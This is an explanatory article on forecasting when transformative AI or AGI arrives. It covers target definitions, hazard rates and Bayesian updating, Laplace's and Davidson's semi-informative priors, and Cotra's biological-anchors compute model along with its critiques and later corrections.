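# Forecasting when and how transformative AI arrives, and how diffuse priors handle surprising evidence

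## What is being forecast, and how uncertainty about a date is written down

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, or have a given effect on the world, and how it will get there. People in the field call these estimates "timelines". They base them on the history of other technologies, the growth of computing power, AI systems' test scores, and the judgement of researchers and experienced forecasters. Governments and companies use timelines to decide how soon to prepare. Well-informed people looking at much the same data give dates ranging from next year to the end of the century and beyond.

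Some of that spread is real disagreement, but some arises because people forecast different things under similar names or summarize a wide range of possible dates as a single year.

### The targets

The broadest target is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined the term roughly this way in 2016. Forecasters often turn it into something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked. Both definitions concern AI's effects, so testing a machine in a laboratory could not establish that transformative AI had arrived.

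Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, as AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. "Most" and "all" are very different standards, and the boundary gets blurrier as systems approach it. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord compares approaching AGI to walking up a mountain into a cloud, where no single step takes the walker inside. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that the leading systems already qualified. Ord sets a higher standard but grants that the matter is debatable.

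Surveys of researchers mostly use a third term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older definition of HLMI is much weaker and requires only that machines can carry out most professions as well as a typical person.

The definition can shift the forecast date by decades. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results, based on 1,580 respondents, in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the researchers put the 50% date for HLMI at 2042. When asked instead when machines could automate every occupation, they answered 2098.

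That 56-year gap is puzzling, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply would seem to leave no occupation in need of people. The researchers who ran the survey say they do not know why it is so large, but suggest that the definitions and the form of the questions explain part of it. Sarma and colleagues, who report an even larger gap from the previous round (2047 against 2116), interpret the later date as including economic deployment as well as ability.

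A forecast of when AI will have an ability is different from a forecast of when that ability will affect the economy. A capable system may first exist inside the company that built it, come into wide use some time later, and only then affect productivity or employment. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. American manufacturing took two to four decades to show sector-wide productivity gains from electricity. Software spreads much faster than wiring (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so we shouldn't assume the same lag for AI.

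The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, mostly avoids the word AGI and uses narrower milestones. Several of them turn on what a company would be willing to give up:

- **Automated Coder.** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define this as AI for which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
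- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI.** It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which makes it the group's nearest equivalent to AGI.
- **Artificial superintelligence.** Its lead over the best humans is twice the lead of the best humans over the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

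Even neighbouring milestones have different forecast dates. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kokotajlo gave 2030 as his median forecast for the Automated Coder and 2031 for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

### Reading a distribution over dates

A forecast is a probability distribution over T, the unknown date on which the chosen target arrives. Forecasters usually draw it as a density curve or a cumulative curve. The area under a density curve between two dates is the chance that T falls between them. A cumulative curve shows F(t) = P(T ≤ t), the chance that the target has arrived by date t. It rises from near zero, levelling off below 100% if the forecaster thinks the target may never arrive.

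Ord's essay reproduces Kokotajlo's distribution for TED-AI as it stood in March 2026. Its mode, the most likely single year, is 2028, but the cumulative probability by then is only 27%. The median, the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, is 2030. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile, in 2027, to the 90th, somewhere after 2050, so it spans about 25 years and leaves a one in five chance that the date falls outside it.

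In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought his median for TED-AI forward by about a year and a half. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% probability of TED-AI before 2028 if nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. The March curve is still a useful example because Ord gives enough of its numbers to calculate with.

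One thing to calculate is the hazard rate, the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before:

h(t) = [F(t) − F(t − 1)] / [1 − F(t − 1)]

The numerator is the probability that falls in year t, and the denominator is the probability remaining at the start of that year. Ord splits Kokotajlo's curve by American presidential term. The second column of the table gives his share for each term, and the other figures are calculated from those shares. The yearly rates assume a constant hazard within each period. The first period had a little under three years left.

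| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of no arrival before it | Chance of arrival, given none before | Equivalent hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 100% | 28% | about 11% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 72% | 49% | about 15% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 37% | 35% | about 10% |
| After January 2037 | 24% | 24% | – | – |

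On this curve, as of March 2026, TED-AI has a 35% chance of arriving during the presidential term that starts in 2029. Someone who held this curve and reached January 2029 without TED-AI, having learned nothing else, would put the chance for the same four years at 49%. The figure rises because the early dates have been ruled out and their probability is spread over the later ones, not because the event has become more likely overall.

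The yearly hazard falls after 2033. At least a tenth of the probability lies beyond 2050, so the hazard between 2037 and the end of 2050 can average no more than about 6% a year. This decline makes sense for someone who expects AI soon but might be wrong about how it works, because if TED-AI hasn't arrived by 2037, their reasons for expecting it soon were probably bad.

The tails of these distributions depend heavily on judgement. In December 2025 Kokotajlo pushed the dates from his group's model back by a year, then widened the distribution by hand until it gave about 9% to dramatic developments by the end of 2026 and 6% to no AGI by 2050. Ord's estimate three months later puts 10% or more beyond 2050. The difference between those two tail figures is too uncertain to rely on.

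### Why the curves lean to the right

Ord shows forecasts from people who disagree sharply about the median, and nearly all have an early peak and a long tail of later dates. A simple reason is that the event cannot happen in the past but could happen arbitrarily far in the future.

Dividing by an uncertain speed also stretches the late side of the forecast. Suppose that AI has eight units of progress still to make and that the best guess for its pace is two units a year, which gives a wait of four years. The wait would be two years at twice that pace and eight years at half of it, so an error by the same factor can move the date two years earlier or four years later. A forecaster who also suspects that AI needs an undiscovered ingredient, or that investment could dry up as it did in earlier "AI winters", will put even more probability on late dates.

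A forecast distribution can be very lopsided. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, put his 10th percentile for the Automated Coder at mid-2027, his median at mid-2032 and his 90th percentile at 2085. His median is five years after his 10th percentile and more than fifty years before his 90th. Asymmetry can also mislead readers of a model's output, because running the model once with every input set to its median may give a date quite different from the median date over many runs with inputs drawn at random (a Monte Carlo simulation).

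### What a single year leaves out

No single number sums up a curve like Kokotajlo's. On the March figures, a forecaster who names the most likely year, the mode, still puts the odds at nearly three to one that the year will pass without the event. The median is a better summary, but Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean roughly three to five. He writes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event has not happened.

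The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 as an illustrative path, on the early side of what its authors expected. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. A co-author's launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Many news outlets still reported the scenario as a precise prediction for 2027.

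When the group released a new model that December, several newspapers reported that the forecasters had postponed their date. Lifland replied in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that journalists had compared an old mode with a new median. The mode and median of a single distribution can be two years apart, as in Ord's example, so comparing them can suggest a delay even when nobody has changed their forecast. In this case Kokotajlo's median had also moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, so the headlines mixed a real delay with an apparent one.

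### Revising a forecast

The arithmetic for changing one's mind is Bayes' rule. A forecaster's distribution before taking account of a particular piece of evidence is the prior, and the distribution afterwards is the posterior. For two rival hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E, the rule in its odds form is:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The vertical bar means "given". The posterior odds are on the left. The first bracket holds the prior odds and the second holds the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival.

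Suppose a forecaster gives AGI before 2032 a probability of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. A new system then doubles the best score on a difficult test. She judges that such a jump had a 60% chance of happening if AGI is coming before 2032 and a 20% chance if it is not. The Bayes factor is 60/20 = 3, so the posterior odds are 1/3 × 3 = 1 and her probability rises to 50%. If she instead thinks the jump had a 50% chance even if AGI is further off, the Bayes factor is only 1.2 and her probability rises to about 29%. The size of her update depends on the ratio of the two chances, not on how impressive the result is.

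How far a forecast moves also depends on its initial shape. A concentrated prior puts most of its probability on a small range of values, and a diffuse prior spreads it over a large range. Someone who puts 80% on the years 2027 to 2029 has a concentrated prior over dates. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but his March curve is diffuse, since how early a distribution is and how wide it is are separate properties. Ord thinks nearly everyone should have a wide distribution.

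### When, and by what route

Two people can assign the same probabilities to every arrival date and still disagree about how fast AI will improve. One may think that AI will take over AI research and then improve enormously within months, while the other expects steady progress over many years. The takeoff is the period from AI that speeds up AI research to AI far beyond human ability, and forecasters assign separate probabilities to its length. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that the time between the Automated Coder and superintelligence would be less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would be less than three years.

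Forecasters disagree widely about how likely AI progress is to speed up sharply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records, gave 8%. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% when they assumed that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects, so part of the disagreement seems to be about whether AI will reach that point.

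When transformative AI arrives and how it arrives are separate questions, but an answer to one can be evidence about the other. In the AI Futures Project's model, with Lifland's inputs, 17% of all simulated futures contain an aggressive feedback loop, in which each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Among the simulations that reach superhuman coding in 2027, the share is 35%. By Bayes' rule, seeing that milestone in 2027 would multiply the odds of such a loop by about 2.6. Kokotajlo is not sure that earlier arrival makes a fast takeoff more likely. He reasons that if AI takes longer to arrive, far more computing power will have accumulated by then, which could make the takeoff extremely fast.

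## Priors built from few facts, and what years without AGI do to them

Bayes' rule revises an existing distribution, so a forecaster needs a starting distribution. One way to get it is to ignore nearly everything about AI except two facts: people have been trying to build AGI for a known number of years, and they haven't succeeded yet.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. Using the fraction of days with a sunrise gives 100% after only three days, which is too confident. Laplace instead assumed that each day has the same unknown chance p of a sunrise, and that before the first day every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises in a row, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) for the next one.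 This is the fraction of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

With AGI the record consists of failures, and the chance of success next year is 1/(N + 2). Researchers founded the field of AI at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2020 they had 64 failed years behind them and the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures is a product in which almost everything cancels:

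65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, which doesn't sound unreasonable. But the same rule, applied at the start of the field, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 1 − 1/11, or 91%, within ten years. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research projects usually take would have rejected those odds. The results also depend on an arbitrary choice of time unit. Counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 1 − 1/121, or more than 99%.

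### A lower starting point

Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, kept Laplace's method and replaced its starting assumption. He defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The forecaster chooses a first-trial probability, which is the chance that the first year of serious effort succeeds. If that is 1/k, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is:

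1 / (k + n/v)

Here v is the number of "virtual successes", which measures how firmly the forecaster holds her initial estimate. Suppose she starts at 1/100 and then sees 100 years without success. Her estimate falls to 1/200 with v = 1, only to 1/110 with v = 10, and to 1/1100 with v = 0.1. Davidson finds the last two updates unreasonable and mostly uses v = 1. Laplace's rule is the special case with k = 2 and v = 1.

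The choice of k matters far more than the choice of v. To constrain it, Davidson looked at four groups of comparable cases:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build.** He lists 11 successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years. Allowing for the failures missing from such a list, he gets a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50.
- **Other transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020.** A first-trial probability above 1/100, applied to all of them, would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs per decade.
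- **Past developments that transformed work and society.** If history contains two of these, the yearly chance of AGI should be below about 1/130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians resolve an open one at a rate of roughly 1 in 170 per year, though proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

He calls all four arguments weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an otherwise helpful explainer, gives the central first-trial probability as 4%. That is actually the chance by 2036 that follows from it.)

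With k = 300 and 64 failures, the chance for 2021 is 1/364. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 through 2036 is 363/364 × … × 378/379 = 363/379, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4.2%. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points. Its last column gives the result for a forecaster who is certain of the yearly chance and so never revises it.

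| First-trial probability | Yearly chance after 64 failures | Chance of AGI, 2021–2036 | Same, if the yearly chance never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 20% | over 99.9% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% | 5.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Sixty-four years without AGI greatly lower an optimist's estimate but barely change a sceptic's. Someone who started at 1/1000 already expected no AGI in those years, so she learned almost nothing from them. This weakens the familiar argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long and failed. On Davidson's numbers, a forecast well below 5% for AGI by 2036 has to come mainly from a belief, held before research began, that AGI would be extremely hard.

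Counting failed years from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, doesn't make the argument work either, because very little research happened in most of those years. If every year counted equally, seven thousand years of failure would push the chance of AGI by 2036 down to about 0.2%. When Davidson instead weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counts for only about 140 to 220 modern years, and his central estimate falls from 4.2% to around 3%.

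### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort when a field is growing quickly, so Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. If the number of researchers grows at a steady percentage rate, each year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year.

American research as a whole grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, and he treats this as the growth rate implicit in the calendar-year estimate. AI research grew by about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers, so a year of it contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years without AGI then count as about 160 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 1 − 459/499, or 8%. Multiplying the trials by 2.5 only doubles the probability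 because it increases the number of past failures as well as future trials.

In the third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run. Davidson assumed that the price of computing would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, and that spending on the largest run would reach somewhere between $100 million and $100 billion. This puts many trials into those 16 years, which helps raise his central estimate to 15%. The estimate also rises because he gives half the weight to a later starting point that excludes most of the earlier failures, on the theory that AGI was out of reach until training runs used a certain minimum of computing power.

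His overall figure combines the three kinds of trial, giving each an initial weight of 30% and putting the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight away from the versions that gave AGI the best odds of arriving before 2020. The result is about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a low end of 1% and a high end of 18%. The prior is very diffuse, with the chance reaching only about 20% by 2100.

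### What the reviewers objected to

Davidson published the report with academic reviews and his replies. The economist Robin Hanson opens his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers whose assumptions readers have to dig for. The assumption most worth examining here is the first-trial probability. Reviewers proposed quite different comparisons for it, including immortality, turning lead into gold and hard business problems. Davidson grants that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three in either direction. When the first-trial probability is small, changing it by a factor of three changes the forecast by nearly as much, so the uncertainty about it seems the most damaging objection.

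Another is that building AGI is not like spinning a wheel repeatedly. It presumably takes many advances, some of which depend on others, and nobody could have finished in 1957. Davidson discusses this in his reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. He tried a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, and kept the chance of success within the first century at 25%. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because the model moves probability from the early years, when success is very unlikely, to later ones.

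That reply works only for someone who has no idea how many achievements are still missing. If she knows that three independent ones remain, each with the 20% chance that Laplace's rule gives, the chance of getting all three by 2036 is 0.2³, or 0.8%. So a view about what today's systems lack can easily outweigh the prior.

One reviewer objected to using a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get 50%, even though a person knows much more about the first. The reviewer preferred a set of distributions with a weight on each, and a decision rule that guards against serious regret. In his reply, Davidson gave an example in which investing in AI safety has a payoff of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing always has a payoff of 1. If one of five equally weighted views holds that AGI is near, investing has an expected payoff of 3/5, so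 a person maximizing expected payoff doesn't invest. A person minimizing the worst regret does invest, because the regret is 2 for wrongly holding back and 1 for wrongly investing. Davidson had used one probability for simplicity and agreed that other decision rules deserved study. The objection doesn't affect his calculations, but it is a reason not to give a policymaker "8%" without further explanation.

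### What an empty year teaches

The last column of the table above assumes a constant, known hazard rate. A forecaster who is certain that AGI has a 1 in 300 chance of arriving each year will still say 1 in 300 after 64 years without AGI, and after 10,000. She considers only one rate possible, so the years without AGI can't shift her belief toward a lower one. Her expected arrival date moves one year later with each year that passes.

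Now suppose she isn't sure of the rate. She gives even odds to a hazard of 10% a year and a hazard of 1%, which makes her chance for the first year 5.5%. Ten years without AGI had a probability of 0.9¹⁰ = 35% under the high rate and 0.99¹⁰ = 90% under the low one. After those ten years, her weight on the high rate drops from 50% to 28%, and her chance for the next year drops to 3.5%. After thirty years without AGI, it is 1.5%. Her forecast falls because each such year is evidence for the low rate, even though the hazard is constant under both hypotheses. Laplace's and Davidson's formulas work the same way, but with a continuous range of rates.

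We can compare two forecasters in the same way. Forecaster A puts 80% on the years 2027 to 2031, spread evenly at 16% a year, and 20% on later dates. Forecaster B puts 2% on each of the 50 years from 2027 to 2076. The table shows how the Bayes factor builds up as years pass without AGI.

| No AGI by the end of | Probability A gave to this | Probability B gave to this | Bayes factor for B over A |
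|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 84% | 98% | 1.2 |
| 2028 | 68% | 96% | 1.4 |
| 2029 | 52% | 94% | 1.8 |
| 2030 | 36% | 92% | 2.6 |
| 2031 | 20% | 90% | 4.5 |

An onlooker who trusted A and B equally at first would give B 82% after five years without AGI. The first of those years would barely change the onlooker's view, since even A thought AGI probably wouldn't arrive that year. If AGI instead arrives in 2029, the Bayes factor is 16/2 = 8 in A's favour, and the onlooker gives A 89%. An arrival within A's window is therefore stronger evidence for A than five empty years are for B.

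A's own forecast changes more abruptly. At the start of 2031 she has 36% of her probability left, and 16% falls in that year, so she puts the chance of AGI in 2031 at 16/36, or 44%. If AGI doesn't arrive that year and she had spread her final 20% evenly over the following 40 years, her chance for 2032 is 0.5/20, or 2.5%. B's is 2/90, or 2.2%. After five years of disagreement they give almost the same chance for 2032, and A's figure depends entirely on how she spread that final 20%, which she may have done without much thought.

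### What the prior leaves out

Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and received yearly notes on the number of researchers, the amount of computing power and whether AGI existed yet. By design, this person knows nothing about what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving or what experts expect. The method is also too coarse to reflect a small change in the definition of AGI.

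In 2021 Davidson thought these omissions made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the day were plainly far from AGI. For readers who agreed, he calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance of it arriving by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. AGI did not arrive by 2025 on his demanding definition, though some people argue that it is already here. But the omitted evidence now mostly suggests that his figures are too low. Kokotajlo's March 2026 curve, for a milestone close to Davidson's AGI, gives 76% by the end of 2036.

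Nobody should use 4.6% as a forecast today. Davidson says that a prior of this kind isn't much use when the evidence it excludes is reliable and informative. The prior can still help show how strong that evidence must be to justify a given forecast. Going from 4.6% to 76% takes a Bayes factor of about 66, so everything the isolated person missed would have to be 66 times as probable if AGI is coming by 2036 as it is if AGI isn't. Someone who thinks the factor is closer to 10 should end up at about 33%. Neither factor can include the growth in researchers and computing power, because Davidson's prior already accounts for it.

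## Models built on the computing power that training needs

Davidson's prior treats growth in computing power as extra attempts at AGI, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much computing power AGI would take. Ajeya Cotra had tried to estimate this in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called "biological anchors" or "Bio Anchors". She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and how much the best-funded AI project could afford each year, then used these estimates to forecast when the project could afford enough.

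These models measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Forecasters compare such numbers in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra warned that her numbers were still changing and that she hadn't settled on values for many of the inputs.

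### From a brain to a date

Cotra started by estimating the computing power of the human brain. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains, the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is roughly equivalent to one FLOP. That makes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, within a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Cotra assumed that an AI system would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

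Training a model takes far more computation than running it. A model of this size would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Judging by existing models, training it would take at least 10³⁰ FLOP, and more if it has a long horizon, meaning that it must act for a long time before finding out how well it did. The founder of a company, for example, may wait ten years. Cotra considered horizons of minutes, hours and years, and each step up multiplies the training computation by about 1,000.

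She also used three anchors that don't start from a brain-sized model. One multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the 10⁹ seconds of childhood and adolescence, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what GPT-3 took. Another adds up the computation in every animal's nervous system since neurons evolved: 10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁰ animals × 10⁵ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP. It treats all the animals as nematode worms because the rest hardly affect the total. The third treats the human genome as a model's parameters.

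The table shows Cotra's medians, which are mostly higher than this rounded arithmetic suggests.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized model, horizon of minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized model, horizon of hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized model, horizon of years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
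| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra's weights add up to 90%. She reserved the other 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are too low, according to Epoch AI's summary of her report.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. For most anchors, she expected better algorithms to halve the required computation every two to three years, up to a total reduction of two to five orders of magnitude. She also assumed that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, until it approached 1% of GDP.

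For the anchor with a horizon of hours, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two years. By 2025, $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and better algorithms would make that equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 methods. Falling prices, better algorithms and growing budgets would then together add about 0.42 orders of magnitude a year. Someone could afford the required 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP about 17 years later, in the early 2040s. By then algorithms would have reached their assumed limit and budgets would be close to theirs, so progress toward the higher anchors would be much slower.

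Combining all the anchors gave Cotra a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022, within two years of that forecast, she revised it to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050.

Her main reason was that she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI. She had been picturing AI that could do nearly all remote work, especially scientific research, but now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon produce the rest. She also thought such systems might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made the shorter horizons more plausible. Her distribution became narrower as well as earlier, with the gap between its 10% and 60% points shrinking from about 32 years to about 24.

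### Where the width comes from

Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If it grows by a constant g orders of magnitude a year, the arrival date is:

T = t₀ + (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ C₀) / g

Here R is the requirement and C₀ is the effective compute available at the starting date t₀. Suppose a forecaster spreads her probability for R evenly over the 12 orders of magnitude just above what projects can afford today. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, it takes 24 years to cross that range, and each year gets about 4% of the probability. If it grows by a full order of magnitude a year, it takes 12 years, and each year gets about 8%. The faster growth halves the width of her distribution over dates, even though she knows no more about what AGI requires.

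A slowdown in the growth of computing power spreads the distribution over more years. If computing power grows by half an order of magnitude a year for the first six orders, and by a tenth of an order a year after that, the first half of a twelve-order range takes 12 years to cross and the second half takes 60. Much of the long tail in Cotra's forecast comes from this kind of slowdown, combined with the very high anchors.

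The forecast also depends on how the forecaster combines the anchors. The economist David Roodman, reviewing a draft in April 2020, mainly criticized Cotra's "ecumenical" approach, which gives each method a share of the weight. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* discusses an alternative, which is to treat the methods as independent measurements of the same quantity and combine them by Bayes' rule. Suppose one method puts the requirement at 10³⁰ and another at 10³⁶, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Giving each method half the weight produces a distribution with a standard deviation of 3.6 orders, compared with only 1.4 under Bayes' rule.

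If computing power grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the standard deviation of the arrival date is about seven years under the weighted mixture and about three under the narrower distribution. The mixture seems the better choice because the anchors are competing hypotheses about what AGI requires. The narrower distribution would peak at 10³³, which is neither method's best estimate.

### Whether brains are evidence about AI

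Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the anchors altogether in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argued that they also use computation in completely different ways, and that comparing their computation sounds reasonable only because we don't know the details.

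The approach had also failed before. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain does 10¹³ operations a second and predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match that speed. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow. On Yudkowsky's account, the date depends on the available hardware, the only factor Moravec had a graph for, as well as on what researchers know and how much hardware AGI requires given that knowledge.

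Cotra represents the growth of knowledge about algorithms as a steady halving of the computation needed to reach a given result. Yudkowsky replied that a steady halving can't describe changes in method. He calculated that, under this assumption, the techniques of 2006 could match any deep learning result of 2021 with about fifty times the computation. But in 2006 researchers could barely train networks with more than a few layers, and had no standard way to turn much more computation into better results.

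Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* says that most of this criticism misses the model's purpose, as he also argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The model estimates when one particular, very expensive route to transformative AI becomes affordable. If that route works, someone could by then take it or a cheaper one, so the date is a soft upper bound on when transformative AI arrives.

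Cotra wrote that the model would probably overestimate the chance of transformative AI for near years such as 2025, because projects would also need data and testing, and underestimate it for distant years such as 2075, when someone would probably have found another route. She treated the result as a rough central estimate. Karnofsky, whose own median was about 2060, valued the model mainly as a reason for people who dismissed transformative AI to take it seriously. He granted that the model gave people who already expected AI soon, on other grounds, no reason to change their minds.

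Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed most directly about whether the compute-intensive route would work. Yudkowsky suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT would stall not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to GPT would probably succeed with decades of further work. Later developments favour Karnofsky's view, although the newer systems also depend on training methods that GPT-3 lacked.

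But calling the model a bound doesn't justify its probabilities. A soft upper bound in the 2050s is compatible with AGI in 2030, whereas "10% by 2031" is a claim about how likely an early arrival is. Yudkowsky conceded that he couldn't call the model useless and also use it to show that the true date would be earlier. He kept both opinions but based his expectation of an earlier date on his own view of AI, and that expectation has held up well.

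### The input that was wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews Cotra's forecast using John Crox's comparison of its inputs with figures from Epoch AI. Cotra came close on spending and hardware prices but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which she put at about 1.3-fold a year when the measured rate was 3-fold. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this led her to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall.

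Crox put the corrected numbers into a 2023 model by Davidson, which extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development. This moved the model's median from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition between 2012 and 2019, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an early system, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimize for a system that nobody has built. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become easy by then, so progress on it didn't reliably indicate progress at the frontier.

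Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had noticed part of the problem by 2022. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* he reran the model with different inputs, and he later put his median for AGI at 2030 or earlier. He objected that Cotra had used single values for important inputs where she should have used distributions. Astral Codex Ten suggests that using distributions might have shown that algorithmic progress was a crucial input and put more probability on early AGI.

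A simplified model that can test this starts with 10²³ FLOP in 2020. It spreads probability for the training requirement evenly over the 12 orders of magnitude from 10²⁸·⁵ to 10⁴⁰·⁵ FLOP, with the midpoint near Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor. It holds growth constant, so its dates are earlier than hers. The first four rows differ only in the rate of algorithmic progress.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Basis | Growth in effective compute per year | Chance of arrival by 2031 | Median |
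|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.3 | Cotra's assumption | × 3.6 | 5% | 2041 |
| × 1.7 | Halving every 16 months, as for AlexNet | × 4.7 | 15% | 2037 |
| × 1.9 | Halving every 13 months, the fastest rate she cited | × 5.3 | 20% | 2036 |
| × 3.0 | Measured later | × 8.3 | 38% | 2033 |
| × 3.0 | Measured later, other inputs also corrected | × 10.7 | 49% | 2031 |

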